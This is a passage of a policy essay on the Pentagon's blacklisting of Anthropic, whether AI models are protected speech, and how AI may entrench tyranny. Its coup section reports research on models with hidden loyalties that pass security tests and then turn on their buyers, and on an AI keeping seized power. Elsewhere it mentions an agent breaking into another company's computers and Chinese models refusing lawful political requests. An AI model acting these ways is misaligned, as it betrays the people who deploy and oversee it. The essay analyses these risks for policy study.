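Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view, because he gave the company's conduct in the press as one of his reasons. The contract dispute also cannot easily explain the scale of the government's response. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms had nothing to do with whether a housing agency could use Claude, or whether a defence contractor could use it in unrelated work. The government admitted to Lin that no law authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.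 The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which the contract dispute could more plausibly explain.

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before Hegseth made his decision. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to installed models, and she saw no emergency that justified acting without hearing from it. The majority pointed out that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute and held that hearing from Anthropic earlier would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may well be true, but it is strange to excuse Hegseth from hearing the company because he had already made up his mind.

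### The case for the Pentagon

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a model that helps to plan operations is part of those operations. If its supplier can forbid lawful uses, he says, an unelected chief executive gains a say in decisions that the Constitution and Congress leave to the president. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier of essential technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters who disliked Anthropic's policy could do nothing about it, and the company could add new limits after the military had come to depend on Claude.

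Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, but a commander under attack would find it alarming to have to make that call. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas was similarly worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an operation fail.

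This argument is less persuasive when the government can choose another supplier, as it could here. It would be much stronger if only one company had a capable model, because its refusal would leave the elected government with no alternative. Hegseth's other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, was at least aimed at that situation. Lin thought the threat undermined Hegseth's case, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security just before he called the company a danger. A department can need a product and still distrust its maker, but it is hard to see why it would force a suspected saboteur to supply its weapons systems.

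"All lawful uses" also gives voters less control than it seems to. In practice the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. But Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allows. That is harder to defend than O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's law-following AI, which would leave elected legislators to set the limits.

### The case for Anthropic

The Pentagon could have protected its authority over military decisions by dropping Claude. If it had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", Lin wrote when she first blocked the designation in March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her order did not require the military to keep Claude. Trump and Hegseth instead tried to drive away the company's other customers. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 worried business customers had contacted it, and that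 the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

A power to ruin suppliers would be especially useful to a government that planned to abuse AI, because companies would be afraid to ask how it would use their products. In October, seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties warned that the D.C. Circuit ruling allowed any administration "to punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also thought developers would stop building in safeguards if each one might lead to a designation.

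Anthropic's allies included people who want very different AI policies. Lukianoff's free-speech organisation, the Cato Institute, Dean Ball, the American Civil Liberties Union, and some employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity all supported the company in court. Someone can oppose the safety rules Amodei wants and still object when the government punishes him for asking for them.

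Anthropic survived the designation and sold shares to the public in November at one of the highest valuations of any company. But Lin had blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott since March, so the company's success does not show that those measures were harmless. A smaller supplier might have lost its customers before any judge ruled.

The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of products that contractors build for the military. This reasonably justifies a narrow exclusion, though Lin observed that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors. The concern about contractors' products does not justify barring those contractors from using Claude in work for unrelated customers, a power that an elected government does not need to keep control of its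 armed forces.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's limits protected citizens, because the company had no way to find out whether the Pentagon was obeying them, and a future chief executive could drop them to win a contract. Limits trained into the model would be more effective, but the D.C. Circuit majority allowed the Pentagon to treat such limits as a risk. Congress could forbid the same uses of every supplier's models, and voters could hold it responsible for the result.

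### The designation that remains

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in military work, and it is not always clear whether office tasks count as military work.

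The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are much broader than the two Lin described, and Michael did not explain the difference.

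Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a 2018 law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers practically every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the court declines, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can use the panel's reading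 of the law against other suppliers.

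## Whether AI models and their output are protected speech

Both courts that reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic agreed that the First Amendment protects public statements by the company's executives, but neither decided whether it protects Claude. The objection that licensing is a prior restraint depends on whether AI models are protected speech. If a model is only a machine, Congress can regulate it almost as freely as it regulates cars.

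The Supreme Court has not settled whether AI models and their output are protected speech. The answer may differ for research papers, weights, a model's output and a user's access to it, because people use each differently. The closest precedent is a 1990s dispute over encryption.

### Encryption and *Bernstein*

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and a short C program. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence. Posting the program online counted as an export because foreigners could download it. The same code also needed a licence if it was on a floppy disk, but not if it was printed on paper.

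Bernstein sued in 1995. During the case, President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export regulations, which the department also used against Fable 5 in June 2026. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

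In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for one another as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, and that the rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials "boundless discretion" and applicants too few procedural protections. This was so even though the rules covered only exports, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak.

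The government had argued that source code is different from other writing because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that a little "direct functionality" cannot remove constitutional protection, because otherwise people would lose their freedom of speech once computers could obey spoken commands. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech, because most people who export it want to use it rather than discuss it.

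Fletcher's ruling was narrower than "code is speech", the phrase campaigners often use to sum up the case. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code, the machine-readable version of a program that a computer runs.

In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so that opinion is not binding precedent. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and the case went back to the trial judge. She dismissed it in 2003 after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, complained that officials had eased the regulations whenever the government looked likely to lose.

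Other courts still adopted much of Fletcher's reasoning. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order was aimed at what the program did and only incidentally restricted what it expressed. A court could likewise accept that an AI model is speech and still uphold a restriction aimed at what the model does.

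### Publishing research

Research papers have the best claim to protection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider it sound policy to classify dangerous AI research, but even they expect courts to treat enforcement as a "classic" prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test associated with that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

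The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article said to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

No court has ruled on an order to classify AI research. The government would probably lose if it tried to suppress a paper on making models reason better, because such a paper is much further from causing a catastrophe than a bomb design is. The government would have a better chance of suppressing a detailed recipe for a pandemic virus. Mark and Scher add that commercial research may receive weaker protection than academic work. The First Amendment only helps people who want to publish, and companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

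### Publishing weights

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) concludes that weights mainly give instructions to a machine, because engineers can read source code but not weights. In its toy example, anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program that creates the model, but the model's weights are a list of numbers that mean nothing even to an expert.

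He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also regards sharing weights as conduct.

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that speech does not have to be readable in its raw form to be protected. The law protects the music on a CD even though nobody can read the marks on the disc. A language model encodes an enormous collection of human writing, and its developers choose what goes into it. If they trained one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC transcripts, the two would give very different answers.

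Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles and curates other people's speech, even if it uses algorithms. On this view, a language model resembles an anthology.

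*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that a later stage of training is expressive, in which Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and train Claude to follow it. Özden compares this with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's custom wedding websites as pure speech and held that Colorado could not force her to make them for same-sex couples.

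The CD comparison is not very convincing, because a CD player reproduces a song that musicians chose to record, while a model writes answers that nobody chose. The argument from curation is better, and would make a law about which books or values a developer may use in training very hard to defend. But it is a weaker reason to protect a model's ability to break into a bank's computers, which isn't an opinion that anyone selected.

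No court has decided whether weights are speech. In how readable they are to people, weights are closer to the object code that Fletcher did not rule on than to Bernstein's program. But some scientists exchange weights to study how models work, and a judge could protect those exchanges without protecting every release. Rozenshtein also concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. A restriction on weights may violate users' rights if it keeps them from using a model.

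### What a model says

The first American court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company and Google after her teenage son became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and killed himself. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds.

Conway refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She thought the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which questioned whether a platform would still be expressing itself if it left decisions about content to AI.

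In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman found this baffling, because speech is words strung together. He thought the only reasonable question for Conway to ask was who the speaker was. The free-speech group FIRE asked for an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties settled. Lyons (2026) observed in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case therefore produced no definitive answer.

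Those who favour protection worry that without it, developers would have to block whole subjects, because they can't check every answer in advance. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026), who works for FIRE, compares this to the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning that authors who feared such lawsuits would avoid useful subjects. Tone also cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

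Opponents of protection reply that speech requires a speaker who means something by it. A brief in *Garcia* by the University of Colorado's technology law clinic (TLPC) argued that chatbots generate text by statistical methods, without human intent. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) describes a related test called "speech certainty", under which people speak only if they know what they said when they said it. A developer does not know what its chatbot told a particular user. In June 2026 a German court, which does not apply the First Amendment, held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, reasoning that they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

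The argument about intent is stronger against a developer than against someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper. It would also go too far if it left output with no protection, because a legislature could then ban chatbots from criticising the president. The law professor Peter Salib, who denies that output is anyone's protected speech, still wants to place it in a category with some First Amendment protection.

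Some of what AI does is clearly not speech. Tone accepts that ordinary liability law can deal with an agent that breaks into another company's computers, as an OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face.

### A user's right to receive it

The First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen, whoever the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling rested on Americans' right to receive the material, even though foreign governments had no right to send it. By the same reasoning, an American user could challenge a ban on Kimi K3 even if Moonshot could not.

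The Free Speech Center reported that Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The ruling is useful to opponents of restriction, but it is strange given that she declined to say whether the output was speech at all. Mark and Scher point out that the right to listen covers only speech, and that hearing a sound, such as a tree falling, does not make its source a speaker.

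The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued that the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption rules, because free expression requires access to software tools. The government could answer that users had many other chatbots. Fletcher rejected a similar argument in 1999, observing that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify making economists get permission to use equations.

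The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court's main reason was that China might obtain Americans' personal data. That reasoning could support a ban on a chatbot hosted in China. It is much less relevant to a Chinese model running on an American server, which need not send any data to China.

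### A bioweapons test before release

Courts review restrictions on speech with different degrees of suspicion. To see how much this matters, imagine a law that requires a government laboratory to test every very large model before release for one ability, guiding an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. The laboratory has 30 days, and nobody may release a model that scores above a published limit. A judge would probably work through three questions:

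1. **Does the law restrict speech?** If the judge regards a model as a tool, the law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and it survives easily.
2. **Is it a prior restraint with adequate safeguards?** If models are speech, developers need permission to speak. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires a decision within a short fixed period and prompt review by a court. It also makes the censor go to court and prove the need for a ban. The standard for refusing permission must be clear as well.
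3. **Does the law depend on content?** If so, the judge applies strict scrutiny, the test in Montana's Right to Compute Act, with its compelling interest and narrow tailoring. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, where the interest only has to be important and the fit can be looser.

The third question is difficult here. The laboratory reads the model's answers about one subject, which looks like a restriction on content. But its purpose is to measure a dangerous ability, not to judge the model's opinions. Mark and Scher think a court could rule either way.

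The law might survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring the government to show that an attack was imminent. Preventing a pandemic is surely as compelling an interest as preventing terrorism.

The government would find it harder to prove that the law was narrowly tailored. A law that exempted open-weight models, as the current voluntary framework does, would miss the models that nobody can recall once they are released. A judge might also ask why the government had to block the whole model if the developer could remove its dangerous knowledge of biology. Training a model to refuse some questions can also change its answers to others. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave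 malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations.

If Congress replaced the published limit with a requirement that models be "trustworthy", the law would probably fail on the second question for much the same reason the encryption rules did.

Courts have begun to rule on free-speech challenges to state AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content after a challenge by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. In March 2026 another federal judge in California declined to suspend a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had argued that the law compelled it to speak. Both are trial-court decisions, and the second was preliminary, but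 they suggest that disclosure rules are more likely to survive in court than bans on particular content.

### Pressure over what models say

Officials can also try to change a model's answers through informal pressure, without a licensing system. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the leading case on such pressure. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it occurred, would violate the First Amendment.

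Officials may still criticise a company and try to persuade it. Judges distinguish persuasion from a threat by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

A regulator who threatened to investigate a developer unless it made its chatbot more favorable to the president would probably violate the First Amendment. But someone would have to reveal the threat before a court could consider it, and the company might prefer to change the chatbot. A developer that proved a violation might still not receive damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Maria Vullo, a former New York regulator accused of pressuring insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

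In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which is itself a political judgement. A supplier that breaks the resulting contract terms may have to pay for its model's removal.

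A government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and the order acknowledges that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A developer could configure a version for agencies and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But if training one model for everybody is cheaper, the government's preferences may reach private users too. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for, but a company that changed its product voluntarily would have little to challenge.

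The Federal Trade Commission's plan to treat ideological bias as a deceptive business practice is more threatening because it applies to products sold to the public. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Commission to explain when state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception.

If a company advertises that it never adjusts political answers but secretly does, the Commission can fairly call this deception. A company that promises only helpful answers has not promised neutrality, and to hold it to neutrality the Commission would have to decide what neutral answers look like. The majority in *Moody* rejected that kind of supervision when it wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

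Democrats have also tried to control AI-generated speech, as California did with its election law. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, Inserra (2024) accused the Biden administration of pressing developers to adopt its views on equity and diversity, and criticised the National Science Foundation for funding AI tools against misinformation and hate speech. Biden's order did not penalise a chatbot for its opinions, so this pressure was milder than an investigation by the Commission. But each administration has treated some political answers as defects that the government should help correct.

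### What a narrow safety law could do

A law that targets specific dangerous abilities would have a good chance of being upheld even if judges decided that models are speech. Congress could probably require developers to protect their model weights from theft, report serious incidents and submit to tests for specific abilities, because these requirements don't depend on the opinions a model expresses. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech objection to California's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, "quite weak", although its three authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. EFF accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

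A power to block releases is riskier legally, especially for open weights. *Freedman* requires the government, rather than the speaker, to go to court because delay harms the speaker. A film board that wrongly approves a film can usually limit the damage later, but that is not true once people have downloaded a model's weights. A court might therefore let officials hold a model back while the developer sues. However, judges already disagree about whether the government must always go to court first, and Fletcher left that question open in *Bernstein*.

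It is also unclear who will bring the case that settles these questions. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment, and asks who outside the labs would have standing to sue. The labs have good reasons to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June. A researcher or customer may be more willing to sue, but Bernstein's case lasted eight years, and the judge dismissed it because the government was no longer threatening him.

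## Whether AI makes tyranny easier to impose and keep

The First Amendment limits American officials' power to restrict what people say, and perhaps what they build. It puts far fewer limits on officials' own use of AI, which was Anthropic's concern when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. That concern depends on a claim about how governments hold on to power, and researchers have begun to test parts of that claim.

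### Why rulers need other people

To watch, arrest or shoot large numbers of people, a ruler needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and informers, any of whom can refuse, stall, leak a document or change sides. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in the Soviet leadership failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Most refusals are less dramatic, such as a clerk losing a file on purpose or an informer not reporting what the neighbours said.

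Depending on so many people is also expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million.

AI that does these jobs will refuse only if someone has trained it to, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to require. To illustrate with invented numbers how much difference this could make, suppose a government wants to check the messages and movements of everyone in a city of one million people.

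- Without AI, one watcher can keep up with 50 residents, so the government needs 20,000 watchers. With a supervisor for every 20 watchers, the total is 21,000 people.
- With AI, software reads everything and flags one resident in a thousand each day. An analyst can check 50 of these 1,000 alerts, so 20 analysts are enough. Another 80 technicians keep the system running, which makes 100 people.

Suppose also that each of these employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist about the programme in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all *n* of them stay silent that year is 0.999 to the power of *n*. That is less than one in a billion for 21,000 people and about 90% for 100. The government can also select more strictly for loyalty when it needs only 100 people.

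In this example, if only ten residents are planning anything, at least 990 of the software's 1,000 daily alerts are false. A democratic police force should find that unacceptable, but a dictator may not mind if innocent people are a little afraid.

The example also covers only surveillance. If 50,000 residents march on the palace, the government still needs thousands of officers to stop them, unless machines can do that job too. AI could therefore weaken the check on surveillance well before it weakens the check on force.

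### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, applied this reasoning to people who want to seize power as well as those who already have it. They considered AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and argued that a very small group, or even one person, could use it to stage a coup in an established democracy. They identified three risk factors:

1. Leaders of a government or army could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. They would then not need human support for a coup.
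2. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. For example, military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them.
3. A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup was possible.

They propose safeguards for both companies and governments. Developers would make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army's drones came from three companies, for example, a secret loyalty in one company's software would not give anyone control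 of the whole army.

Some of these safeguards conflict with current American practice. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic lets the Pentagon treat the refusals a supplier trains into its model as a risk, even though these would include a refusal to help with a coup.

The report's main weakness is that nobody has staged such a coup, so it has to rely on reasoning about AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which today's AI cannot do. The third risk factor also requires a large lead. If rival companies and open-weight developers are only a few months behind, the plotters' exclusive access soon ends. Davidson and colleagues answer that one project could pull far ahead once AI automates AI research. Davidson mainly researches how fast AI might take off, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), so he presumably takes this possibility more seriously than most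 people do.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to take over a country has to trust the AI, because few humans are left to control it during the takeover. An AI with goals of its own could keep the power for itself. If this is right, a plotter has a selfish reason to hesitate, though people who attempt coups may accept the risk.

The safeguards can also work against one another. A government that oversees AI projects more closely can catch an executive who builds a secret loyalty into a model, but it also learns what the strongest models can do, and a head of government is one of the potential threats the report describes. Sharing those models with more people makes exclusive access less likely, but more people could then misuse them for hacking or biological weapons.

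### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of AI and political control concern facial recognition, a much less advanced technology than frontier AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether police forces in China buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

They used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They combined these records with the companies' software registrations and export deals.

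Unrest in a prefecture (roughly the size of a large county or small province) led its security agencies to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

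Measuring the effect on later protests was harder. Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. Unrest is more likely in some conditions than others, and no police force chooses its thunderstorms. They then checked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more of the technology. In their basic estimate, with everything in standard deviations:

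effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police facial recognition relative to the average)

An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition cut the weather's effect by a quarter. Where the police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals. These comparisons make it less likely that better government explains the smaller effect in places with more police AI.

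The result is suggestive, but two of the four versions of the quarter estimate reach only the weakest conventional level of statistical significance. The contracts also do not show how officers used the software. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data end before language models were widely used.

The same study also found that a year after a police department bought the technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its new recruits had desk jobs. If this pattern holds, a Chinese city needs fewer patrol officers who might refuse to break up a protest, but it still needs people to make arrests.

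The purchases also helped the suppliers. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%, many of them for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. By buying surveillance tools out of fear of protest, one government may therefore have improved them and made them easier for other governments to buy.

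### What Chinese models refuse to say

China openly imposes the kind of rule Lukianoff warned Congress about in 2024, one that keeps some answers out of AI models. Pan and Xu describe China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 demands "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws.

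The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules. It has audited models to see whether they answer politically sensitive questions as it wants, and in a campaign between April and July 2025 it made companies strengthen their filters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025. This is in effect a licensing system, and its tests cover the political opinions in models' answers.

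Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. The gap was much smaller for less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and the version tested was released before the measures took effect. Pan and Xu still warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

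How often a model refuses depends heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broad range of social issues and found that DeepSeek's models refused only about 2.5% of the time, often on subjects that are sensitive in China.

More recently, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the place where a request is set affects how often models refuse it. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government, for a total of 216 versions. Some requests asked for help organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the requests in English.

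| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Helps people organise | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it recommended the official channels. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials tolerate much criticism but try to stop people from acting together. A government with that aim has good reason to want models that won't help people organise.

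Liu and colleagues could not tell whether regulation caused this pattern either. The American models were also more cautious about China, but much less so. When requests were in Chinese, the difference between those about China and those about other places was smaller, partly because the Chinese models more often avoided a question without openly refusing it.

Censorship can also reach models that no Chinese regulator has approved. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state media in the training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported the same pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A government that controls its newspapers may therefore have some influence over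 foreign chatbots without asking their developers for anything.

### What American law lets the government see

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private communications. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The agencies have almost 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), and some of them communicate with Americans. Those conversations go into the same database, which the FBI can search for an American's name without a warrant.

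Opponents of a warrant rule say it would slow investigations of terrorism and espionage. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that agents should not need a warrant to look at information the government has already lawfully collected. Supporters of the rule in both parties reply that the government would have needed a warrant if it had sought an American's messages from the start.

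Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. In March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the collection until March 2027. In the same ruling, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that a 2024 law requires. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September and did not, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Two senators complained in October to the attorney general and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

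The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI followed the rules in 98.6% of its searches for Americans in the year to April 2025. Such a figure may omit searches that analysts do not record as searches.

By 18 November Congress still had not decided whether to put a renewal of Section 702 in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection. But he wanted a renewal soon in case internet companies stopped cooperating. So even an intelligence agency depends on people who might refuse to help, although here they are company executives and their lawyers.

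Agencies can also buy data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to information anyone can buy. Phone apps collect users' locations, and brokers sell the data to customers including the FBI, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). A civil-liberties coalition asked Congress in November to ban such purchases.

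Some of the people who might have noticed abuses have lost their jobs. Mother Jones also reports that Trump removed every Democratic member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which independently reviews programmes like Section 702, and that the FBI closed the office that audited its searches.

### Facial recognition and databases at ICE

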